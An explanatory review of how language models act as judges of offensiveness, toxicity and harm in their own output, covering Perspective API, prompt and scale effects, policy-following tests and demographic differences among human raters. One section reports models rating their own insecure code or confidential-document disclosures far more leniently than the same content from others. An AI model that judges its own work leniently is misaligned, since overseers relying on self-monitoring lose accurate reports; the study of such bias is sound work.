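# Whose definition of harm a language model uses when it judges its own text

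## What it means for a model to judge its own text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Developers can also ask it to rate text, often its own. A *self-judgment* is a model's verdict or score on whether text it produced is offensive, toxic or harmful. Developers use self-judgments to block a reply before a user sees it, to have the model rewrite the reply, or to keep the text out of the next model's training data. People disagree about what is offensive, partly along lines of race, education, politics and dialect, so a model's verdicts can match some people's judgments better than others'.

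Suppose a user asks a model for dialogue between two friends, and one line is "I saw his ass yesterday." A filter sends the line back to the same model with the question "Is this sentence offensive?", and the model answers "Yes". Many readers would agree because the line contains a swear word. Others would be puzzled, because the sentence just means "I saw him yesterday" in African American English (AAE), a family of rule-governed varieties of US English spoken mainly, but not only, by Black Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used this pair of sentences in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* to illustrate how an automatic scorer can penalise a phrase that AAE speakers understand as non-toxic. Whether the filter keeps the line or cuts it, it applies one group of readers' standard to everyone.

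### Models, raters and labels

A language model writes everything by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, describes how the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run trillions of tokens through the model, most of them from the web, and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

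A model with only this training is a *base model*. It only continues text, so when given the question "Is this sentence offensive?", it may well write another survey question instead of answering. Developers turn it into an *instruction-tuned model* by training it further on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on comparisons between better and worse answers. The familiar chatbots are instruction-tuned. Either type can serve as a *judge*, a language model asked to rate text, whether or not it wrote that text.

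The model reaches its verdict by the same kind of prediction, giving "Yes" a higher probability than "No" as the continuation after the question. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) named this procedure self-diagnosis, but also used the name for one model rating another model's output. This loose usage is common in the literature, and it matters later because a model may judge its own text differently from text from other sources.

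*Raters*, also called annotators, are people who read texts for a dataset and answer a question about each one. A rater's answer is a *label*. Most datasets collect several labels for each text and combine them into a single *gold label*, usually the majority or the average, which users of the dataset then treat as correct.

Averaging raters' scores into one gold label can hide how much they disagreed. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) includes a Reddit comment that opens with a swear word and complains about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Two of the men chose the second point and two the middle one. Among the women, two chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. If the five points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, both groups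 average 0.375, and an averaged gold label would mark the comment as mildly offensive. The label would not show that one woman found it very offensive and two found it not offensive at all. Eight raters are far too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but an average can hide the same split in a much larger group.

### Offensiveness, toxicity, hate speech and harm

These words are often used as synonyms. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), legal systems, platforms and research communities use overlapping but not equivalent notions, and researchers have given different names to what is effectively the same data. The distinctions are still worth keeping, because a text can fit one of these terms but not another.

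Offensiveness depends on how a reader reacts. Sap and colleagues asked raters whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be seen as offensive to anyone. A person can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so "is this offensive?" could mean either one.

Toxicity is closer to a matter of manners. The usual wording, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" language, comes from Perspective API, a free service that has scored text for toxicity since 2017 and belongs to Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's full definition adds that the comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that the same rude comment repels some readers and draws others in, so the definition treats readers' reactions as a property of the text.

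The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. International human rights law has no universal definition, according to the same page. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), a paper on building classifiers, made a similar distinction by sorting tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither.

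Whether a text is harmful depends on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* cites Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Much harm in this sense involves no rudeness, but rude language can also be harmful. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists offence, psychological harm and, where the text incites violence, material harm as possible effects of toxic text.

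A person who swears at a jammed printer uses language that some people find offensive, but isn't attacking any group. The slogan "Arabs out of France" contains no slur or swear word, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among cases that governments have punished or tried to punish as hate speech. Small changes of target also matter. *THOS* (2023), a dataset of tweets labelled separately for hate and for offence, contrasts a joke about somebody's sunburn, which is not hate speech, with a joke about other people's skin colour, which in most contexts can be.

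Researchers often have a judge score replies against a written scale, and a courteous, well-written reply advising a diabetic to stop taking insulin would score quite differently on two such scales. The scale in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) measures toxicity, and its lowest score is only for replies that are respectful, professional and appropriate, so the insulin advice would probably score at or near the bottom. The scale in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measures harmfulness based on what could happen if a user believed or acted on the reply, and it explicitly lists unsafe advice, so the same reply should score high.

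Most of the evidence on whose judgments models match concerns offensiveness and toxicity, which are narrower than harm. In *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, hate is one hazard category among several, including suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, nonviolent crimes, and bad specialised advice on health, law or money. A judge could share one group's sense of what is rude and another group's sense of what is dangerous. For *PluriHarms*, which covers harm more broadly, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. The scale ran from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children), and participants were told to place everything in between by their own values. However, they rated requests that users might make, not a model's responses.

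### Where a definition can enter

When a model judges its own text, a definition of harm can come from the wording of the question, the text the model learned from, the feedback used in later training, and the labels used to check its judgments.

The wording of the prompt is the easiest to see. In the toxicity scale just mentioned, a score of 2 out of 5, "minimally toxic", covers replies with "slight informality". A judge that follows this instruction has grounds to mark down slang, or a casual sentence in AAE, even when it insults no one. Whoever wrote the prompt made that decision, perhaps without much thought. Some developers openly hand the decision over by building guard models, language models that screen text, which can take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition.

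If a question asks whether a text is "toxic" without defining the word, the judge has only its training to rely on. A model trained on web text learns which sentences people tend to call toxic and the contexts in which the word appears. Barolo notes that patterns common in the training text become common in the output while rare ones stay rare, so people who write a lot online influence the model's use of the word more than people who write little. Developers also remove text before training, which introduces somebody's definition even earlier. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective API to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. When such a filter wrongly flags a community's ordinary speech, the model is trained on less of it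 and has less chance to learn that it is ordinary.

Nobody can write a formula for what people want from a model, so after pre-training, developers collect comparisons between pairs of replies and train the model towards the preferred ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls these preference data a "proxy signal" for human wishes that are hard to define exactly. Raters may never be asked whether a reply is offensive, but if they keep choosing the one without the swear word, the model can still learn to treat swearing as a fault, and this may well affect its verdicts. Some developers have another model make the comparisons, but that model's standards came from somewhere too.

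Labels work differently from the other three routes. They determine which judges count as accurate, and therefore which ones people go on to use, but they don't change a judge's verdicts. The routes can also be closely connected. Schick and colleagues adapted the wording of their toxicity question from Perspective API, dropping the part about people leaving a discussion, and then used Perspective API's scores as the labels. A model that does well on such a test agrees with Perspective API, but the test doesn't measure whether it agrees with any particular group of readers.

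Perspective API's developers trained it on labels from paid raters, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw never documented who those raters were, so it is unclear whose judgments its scores reflect. They also found that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. The same service labelled datasets, filtered training text and graded the finished models, so an error made at one stage could be counted as correct at the next. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked the company to release the raters' guidelines and the old model versions before then.

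### From "the model's own view" to a testable question

The phrase "the model's own view" explains little, because a developer who lets a model decide for itself what is harmful is in practice adopting some blend of the standards of the prompt writer, a great many web authors and a much smaller number of paid raters. Nobody can tell from a "Yes" how much each group contributed, but comparing models can separate some of these influences. Many developers publish both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which share the same pre-training. If the two give different verdicts on the same text under the same question, the later training is the first place to look for the cause.

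Outsiders can seldom trace the definition back through the training data, because companies disclose little of it. Researchers mostly compare a judge's verdicts with those of people whose backgrounds they know. For Occhipinti and colleagues, the relevant question about a judge becomes "whose judgments it reproduces", as well as how accurate it is. To answer it, a researcher needs texts that several people have rated, a record of who gave each rating, and the model's verdicts on the same texts. The researcher can then measure how closely the verdicts match each group's ratings. A close match with one group does not prove that its members supplied the definition, since two groups can agree on most texts and a model can reach the same answers by a cruder route, such as reacting to swear words.

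Part of any gap may also have nothing to do with values. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement that comes from a vague task, from a text that lacks context, and from the raters themselves. Its example of the last is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. A reclaimed slur is a case of missing context, because the reader has to know who is speaking. This case is harder when a model judges its own text than when the text is human, because the model belongs to no community that could have reclaimed the word, and readers may reasonably disagree about whether to judge the line as the model's speech or a character's.

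A gap between the judge's score and a group's average affects a filter's decision only when the two fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Suppose a filter removes every text that scores 0.5 or more. If the judge scores a text at 0.55 and the group's average is 0.45, the filter removes a text the group would have kept. If the scores were 0.90 and 0.80, the gap would be just as wide, but the text would be removed under either score. The average gap between a judge and a group is therefore of little use in predicting a filter's effect without also knowing how many texts score near the cut-off and whose texts they are.

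Most of the available comparisons use text that people wrote. A judge that tracks one group's ratings of Reddit comments may behave differently on its own output, for example by rating it more leniently. *Play Favorites* (2025), which covers judges that rate the quality of replies, explains that such leniency is hard to check because a model that gives its own replies higher scores might be biased or might have written better replies. Telling these apart requires human ratings of the same machine-written text.

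## Getting a judgment of harm out of the model

Researchers can ask a chatbot directly whether a sentence is offensive, because it has been trained to answer questions. In 2021 Schick and colleagues used base models, which only continue text, so they had to write a prompt whose most natural continuation was a verdict. Prompts for model judges in 2026 still have much the same parts: the text, a description of what to look for, and a question with a fixed set of answers.

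### Self-diagnosis

Their prompt puts the text in quotation marks, asks "Does the above text contain" followed by a description of the attribute, and stops after the word "Answer:". In their example the text is "I'm going to hunt you down!" and the attribute is "a threat". They didn't let the model write a reply. Instead they read off the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and computed

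p(y | x) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where x is the text and y is the attribute. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, with the other 0.92 going to all the remaining tokens, the score is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. Dividing by the sum puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1. It also hides how unlikely the model was to answer the question at all, since probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 give 0.75 too.

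To test the method, Schick and colleagues took sentences that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written for the dataset *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They tested six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 sentences that Perspective API scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest, and counted a sentence as having the attribute if its score was above 50%. They then had four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of T5, a family of Google models, judge the sentences.

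Larger models did much better. The smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, GPT-2 XL, agreed with the labels 72.7% of the time on average, and its scores correlated with Perspective API's at 0.51. The largest T5, with about seven times as many parameters, reached 87.3% agreement and a correlation of 0.74.

The T5 result is more impressive, but T5 was rating sentences that GPT-2 had written, not its own. The task was also easier because Schick and colleagues kept only the top and bottom scorers. They left out the sentences in the middle, which is probably where people disagree most and where a filter's cut-off matters most. The test therefore shows that a large base model can tell very toxic text from harmless text without any labelled training examples, which was a surprising finding in 2021, but it provides little evidence about borderline cases. Schick and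 colleagues also used this ability to steer a model away from toxic words as it writes, a method they called self-debiasing.

### What agreement with Perspective API measures

Schick and colleagues expected other definitions of toxicity to do worse because the labels and most of the attribute descriptions came from Perspective API. They tested two alternatives, "offensive, abusive or hateful language" and the bare phrase "toxic language", which left the model to supply the meaning. Both T5 models lost accuracy with these, while GPT-2 XL did about equally well with every version. Smaller models did no better than chance with the bare phrase, though some improved with "offensive, abusive or hateful language". T5 may have lost accuracy because it followed the new wording faithfully and so moved away from Perspective API's definition, not because it judged toxicity worse.

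Schick and colleagues acknowledged that the reference scores were imperfect. They cited an earlier finding that human ratings of toxicity had a correlation of 0.65 with Perspective API on a small sample of texts, and noted that GPT-2 XL's toxicity scores had a similar correlation, 0.64, on their own test set. These figures don't show that the model judges toxicity about as well as people do. They come from different texts, and the test set kept only the extremes, which tends to raise a correlation. Even if the texts were identical, the human ratings and the model's scores could have a correlation with each other anywhere between about −0.17 and almost 1. For example, both might match Perspective API on swear words but differ from each other on everything else.

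Perspective API's scores predict what human raters would say. Its developers trained the first version on 100,000 comments with ten annotations each, according to *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021). By 2020 the training data included comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues trained a later version on 38 million records, most of them in English (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022). Those records came from comments that customers had sent to the service, and human annotators labelled them for toxicity.

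Jigsaw's public datasets show how such labels are made. For one, about 5,000 crowdworkers rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Another contains comments from Civil Comments, a platform that about 50 English-language news sites used until 2017. Up to ten raters marked each of these comments as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic" (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026, *Change the Number, Change the Answer*). The published score is the share who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", so a comment scores 0.6 if six out of ten raters chose either label.

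A score of 0.6 from Perspective API itself is harder to interpret. *RealToxicityPrompts* treated the service's score as the probability that a text is toxic, which would make 0.5 a natural cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. They say the score doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many raters would object to it. The score also depends on the raters behind it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that the service matched white raters' perceptions of toxicity in AAE better than Black raters'.

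The labels also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. A judge's measured accuracy could therefore differ a lot between the two versions even if its verdicts stayed the same.

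*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared Perspective API's toxicity scores with human ratings of machine-written text. Among texts that the service scored above 0.75, the correlation dropped significantly after the researchers applied techniques to reduce toxicity. The service may still be good at finding toxic comments on a forum, but its high scores are a poorer guide to what people find toxic in the output of a model that has already learned to avoid obvious abuse.

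After the service closes at the end of December 2026, researchers can still compare new judges with the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. But they won't be able to use the service to score new text, including anything later models write.

### Probabilities, written answers and scales

A developer can still read the model's token probabilities, as Schick and colleagues did, or let the model write its answer. Probabilities carry more information. If the model always writes the likelier word, texts that score 0.55 and 0.95 both get a "Yes", but a developer who has the scores can set the cut-off at 0.8 and keep the first text. Using the scores this way requires choosing a cut-off, which Schick and colleagues did with 2,000 labelled examples. The reference labels in their test therefore helped determine the verdicts as well as grade them.

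A model may also fail to give a usable written answer. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, told their judges to answer only "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE". They dropped two models that too often failed to give a usable answer. They also left Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of some experiments because content filtering prevented it from giving a usable verdict on more than 10% of the texts in one benchmark. A filter built on written answers needs a rule for texts without a verdict. These texts are unlikely to be a random sample, since the content most likely to trigger a provider's filter is also the content that most needs a verdict.

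If the developer asks for a number, the choice of scale has a large effect on the model's judgment. Jo and colleagues had five models, including small versions of GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.5, rate 5,000 Civil Comments texts for toxicity. They varied whether the scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, whether it allowed decimals, and whether it included negative numbers. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal bands: not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. Changing one feature of the scale moved between 29% and 40% of the comments into a different band, depending on the feature. For ratings of how positive or negative film reviews were, the figure was only 8% to 10%.

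Negative numbers caused the most trouble. The models seemed to treat zero as "not toxic" even when the scale ran from −5 to +5. A mildly rude comment might then get +2, which converts to 0.7 and lands in the top band. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same comment might get 2, which converts to 0.2 and lands in the bottom band. In such a case the model's judgment is the same on both scales, and the conversion causes the error. This explains only some of the instability, because changing the number of points or allowing decimals also moved many comments. For toxicity, Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers, where the lowest number means no toxicity.

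They also tried to reduce the instability with a detailed rubric, which had the model score several aspects of toxicity before giving a final number, but it made almost no difference. More reasoning before the answer reduced the instability slightly in the three open models they tested. The same model, given the same instructions, also agreed with human labels more on some scales than on others. A researcher comparing two judges against the same group of raters could therefore mistake a difference in scales for a difference in values.

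Rephrasing the question seems to matter less than it used to. In 2021, removing just the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced accuracy for almost all of Schick and colleagues' models, though replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" had little effect. Alloula and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword their instructions in three ways without changing the content, and most of their judges stayed about as accurate. Individual verdicts can still change, however, because a judge can get different texts wrong under each wording and have the same overall accuracy.

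### Whether judges follow a written definition

A written policy in the prompt can settle whose definition of harm applies, but only if the judge follows the policy. Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges do this, using 13 models that companies released between 2024 and March 2026. Ten were general models and three were guard models.

The main dataset had 779 requests to an AI system in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, each with a reply from one of five models. Human annotators recorded which safety category, if any, each text touched on, and whether its content was neutral and informational or serious. These labels let Alloula and colleagues work out the correct verdict under any policy they wrote. Their standard policy counted only serious content as unsafe, in five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate.

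Removing the standard policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by no more than two percentage points, which suggests that they had already learned something close to that policy in training. If the policy in the prompt matches what a judge would have done anyway, high accuracy on an ordinary test can't show whether the judge is using the policy.

Alloula and colleagues then wrote two policies that differed from the standard one. The mixed policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The strict policy classified any mention of a safety category as unsafe, including the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" To follow these policies, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the requests, but they changed about 5% on average.

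To test whether the judges had failed because they didn't understand the new policies, Alloula and colleagues kept the rules the same but removed every mention of safety, and asked the judges to sort texts into "1" or "2". On the requests, the judges now changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to trigger a boundary the judge learned in training, which competes with the written policy.

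The table shows the results of the relabelling for requests and for replies. The figures are balanced accuracy in per cent, the average of a judge's accuracy on safe texts and on unsafe ones, so guessing would give 50.

| Policy in the prompt | Requests, "safe/unsafe" | Requests, "1/2" | Replies, "safe/unsafe" | Replies, "1/2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Mixed | 57.5 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
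| Strict | 54.1 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 49.4 |

The columns for replies are more relevant to self-judgment, because models wrote that text. On replies, the unusual policies lowered the judges' scores by only about four points, versus 10 to 13 on requests. The neutral labels barely helped with the mixed policy, and with the strict one they brought the judges down to the level of guessing, so relabelling is not a dependable fix for a filter on model output. Some of the judges were among the five models that wrote the replies, but these averages combine results on their own text with results on text from other models.

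Judges also differed in how readily they changed their verdicts. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most willing and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least, and neither tendency was associated with higher accuracy. As a control, Alloula and colleagues gave the judges an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges followed it, even when that meant calling harmful requests safe. The Claude models, a small Cohere model and one of the guard models got more than 15% of these requests wrong. Some developers may want a judge that resists such a policy, because one that accepts any policy will also accept a malicious one.

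Other evidence is a little more encouraging. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Weng and colleagues in which some judges did adapt when the definition of safety changed from strict to lenient, though it covered only four judges and that single change. Neither experiment asked a judge to adopt a particular community's sense of what is rude. Still, a community that wrote its own policy for a filter would have good reason to check whether the verdicts changed, because, according to Alloula and colleagues, people who intend to apply their own policy may end up applying that of a large AI company. Some developers try to shift the verdict by describing a reader in the prompt instead of a rule.

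The judges were better at using facts than at using new rules. On 194 English requests built around slang and events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations barely lowered the score. A developer could use explanations to reduce misunderstandings of dialect, for example by noting that "his ass" can simply mean "him". But judges mostly changed their verdicts on texts with rare words, and "ass" is common, so this note might help less than one about a word the judge has never seen.

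### Leniency towards the model's own text

A model acting as judge may also be lenient toward text because it wrote it. Researchers have mostly studied this leniency in judgments of quality. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues review several such experiments in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). In one from 2025, Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers and found that models' preference for their own answers did the most damage when those answers were wrong. In another, Tsui and colleagues found that models corrected errors in text from elsewhere but missed identical errors in their own. Both experiments concern correctness, so they give reason to suspect that models are also lenient about their own offensive text, but they don't measure it.

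Khullar and colleagues ran a more direct test, which covered some kinds of harm. They had ten models rate the same content in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the content appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own work, either earlier in the conversation or in the same reply as the rating. Because the content stayed the same, better writing couldn't explain a more favourable rating. They called the difference in ratings self-attribution bias.

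One experiment tested only judgments of quality. Models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct, and the researchers ran each fix to see whether it worked. They measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen failing one. The figure was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when the judge rated its own fix later in the same conversation, and 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. A different model rating the same fixes stayed at 99% in both of the latter positions. The bias mostly raised the scores of failing fixes, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

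The experiments on harm mainly concerned security. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on the bias.

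Telling a judge that it had written the code changed its rating little, usually by less than half a point out of 10. The position of the text in the conversation mattered much more, and this effect was usually strongest when the judge really had written the text. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of texts from other sources could therefore miss the problem completely.

The evidence that models are lenient about their own text is weaker for text that people call offensive. In one experiment, the models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas from Reddit and rated how harmful the stories were. The shift towards leniency tended to be larger when the same model wrote and judged the story. In another, the models rated essays on ethical questions. They hadn't written the essays, but the prompt sometimes presented the essays as theirs. When it did, seven of the ten models rated the essays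 as more harmful on average, although Khullar and colleagues describe the models as generally more lenient in this case. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points stricter for Gemma 3. Leniency about insecure code therefore isn't good evidence of leniency about offensive text.

The practical remedy is simply to paste the text into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This removes the effect of position, but the model that judges the text still has the same training as the model that wrote it. If that training taught it that a certain kind of joke is harmless, it will write the joke and then approve it in any conversation. Khullar and colleagues' comparison would show no bias in that case, because both ratings would be equally lenient.

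## Who the human raters are and how their judgments differ

A language model's judgments of harm can be lenient by one group's standard and strict by another's, and only ratings from people can show which. Most datasets of offensive language don't help much because their creators said little about the raters. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a 2020 review of 63 such datasets, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the raters.

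### What a human reference needs

A single rating can't show whether a text is unusually rude or the rater is unusually strict, so several people have to rate each text. People from different groups also have to rate the same texts, since otherwise a group could look strict just because it received ruder ones. And the dataset has to keep *disaggregated labels*, which record each rater's judgment separately, with information about the rater.

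Information about raters' backgrounds should come from the raters themselves. Pei and Jurgens got some demographic details from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, but asked again at the end of their survey so that people could describe themselves and choose what to share. More than 95% filled in the questionnaire. Ideally, a dataset also records beliefs. A researcher who knows that a rater is a white woman of 40 still doesn't know what she thinks about swearing, racism or free speech, any of which may affect her ratings more than her age does.

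### The main datasets

Five projects come close to meeting these conditions. Pei and Jurgens collected ratings of Reddit comments for POPQUORN. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited people in 21 countries for *D3CODE*. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe the largest dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people rate a chatbot's replies in two separate collections. Li and colleagues asked people about requests to an AI system for PluriHarms.

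| Dataset | What people rated | Texts | Raters | Ratings per text | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 on average | US, through Prolific, matching the population's sex, age and race |
| DICES-350 | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 350 | 123, of whom 19 failed quality checks | 104 after the checks | US, with similar numbers from several racial groups |
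| DICES-990 | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 990 | 173 | 60 to 70 | US and India |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of online comments | 4,554 | 4,309 | At least 24 | 21 countries, through an online survey panel |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Ten aspects of hatefulness in social media comments | 50,070 | 11,143 | About 4 | US, through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| PluriHarms | Harm from answering a request | 150 | 100 | 100 | US, through Prolific |

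DICES comes closest to self-judgment because a chatbot wrote the text being judged, although it was an older model than the one a developer would test as a judge today. People tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply in conversations of up to five turns. For DICES-350, raters then answered 16 questions about its last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the reply counted as unsafe for that rater, so "unsafe" could mean anything from inciting hatred to promoting a brand. Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they were much stricter. They called 30% of the conversations unsafe that most of the raters considered safe, while the reverse happened in 4%.

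Measuring Hate Speech has far more texts but few ratings of each. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) gives an average of about four raters per comment, who also reported their race. With so few, a comment's average could depend heavily on whether it happened to reach strict or lenient people. Kennedy and colleagues dealt with this by estimating each rater's strictness along with each comment's hatefulness, using the equation

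log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here p_k is the probability that a rater picks label k on one of the ten questions, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next label down. θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on that question, and τ is how hard it is to move up to label k. α is the rater's own value, which Kennedy and colleagues call severity. The equation subtracts α, so a rater with a high α is reluctant to pick the more hateful label, much as a severe examiner is reluctant to give high marks. If two raters' α values differ by 0.7, the rater with the lower value has about twice the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring labels.

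Kennedy and colleagues put all the raters on the same scale by including six comments from a shared reference set among the 26 that each person rated. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes this set as 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each, which also makes it the best part of the dataset for comparing how different groups rate the same comment. The method's weakness is that it assigns each person a single level of strictness, which doesn't fit someone who is strict about swearing but lenient about racism.

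Several of these projects also deliberately favoured borderline texts. Davani and colleagues, for example, chose half their comments from those earlier raters had disagreed about, and 64% of the requests in PluriHarms come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Borderline texts help reveal differences between groups, but people probably disagree less about a chatbot's ordinary output.

### Race, age and gender

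Pei and Jurgens asked people to rate how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. After adjusting for the comment and for raters' other characteristics, they found that Black raters' scores averaged 0.29 points higher than white raters'. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Scores didn't differ significantly between men and women or between people with different levels of education.

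These differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest. Each person rated 50 comments, and the analysis adjusted for the comment but not for the rater. It therefore treated one unusually strict person's 50 scores as separate evidence about that person's group. A representative US sample of 262 people includes only a few dozen Black raters, so a handful of strict or lenient people could noticeably affect the results.

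The comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. White raters' average scores correlated with those at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original raters were more likely to be white, but group size could produce much the same result. With fewer than nine raters per comment, the white average usually combines several people's scores and the Black average only one or two. An average of so few scores is noisy, which lowers its correlation with the earlier scores.

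### Beliefs and the type of text

*Annotators with Attitudes* reports two experiments that measured raters' beliefs as well as their demographics. In the first, 641 people in the US rated 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, including one that asked why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Each post fitted only one category, so the researchers could separate reactions to racism, dialect and swearing.

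The raters came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks whose workers tend to be white and liberal. To get a more varied group, the researchers asked workers about their race and politics beforehand and encouraged people of colour and conservatives to take part. Even so, 85% of the raters were white and 13% were Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative.

The raters scored how offensive each post was to them and how offensive it could be to anyone. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86, so the researchers averaged them. Raters also scored how racist each post was, then answered questions about their own beliefs. The scale for racist beliefs, for instance, measured how much they agreed that discrimination is no longer a problem in the US or that minorities are too demanding.

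The table shows how strongly each belief was correlated with offensiveness ratings. A positive number means people who held the belief more strongly rated the posts as more offensive, and a dash means the researchers found no significant association.

| Rater's belief or attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Posts with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Hate speech does harm | +0.45 | – | – |
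| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – | – |
| Altruism | +0.38 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | +0.17 |
| Empathy | +0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | +0.25 |
| There is one correct way to use English | −0.15 | – | +0.11 |

Conservatives and traditionalists were more lenient than others about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, so no single level of strictness can describe these raters. A model could also match conservatives on one kind of text and liberals on another, and its average agreement with each group would then be a poor guide to how it treats either kind of text.

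Raters' race and gender mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters scored them 3.59. That gap is 0.30 times the typical spread of ratings within each group (Cohen's *d*). Women found the posts more offensive than men did, by about the same margin.

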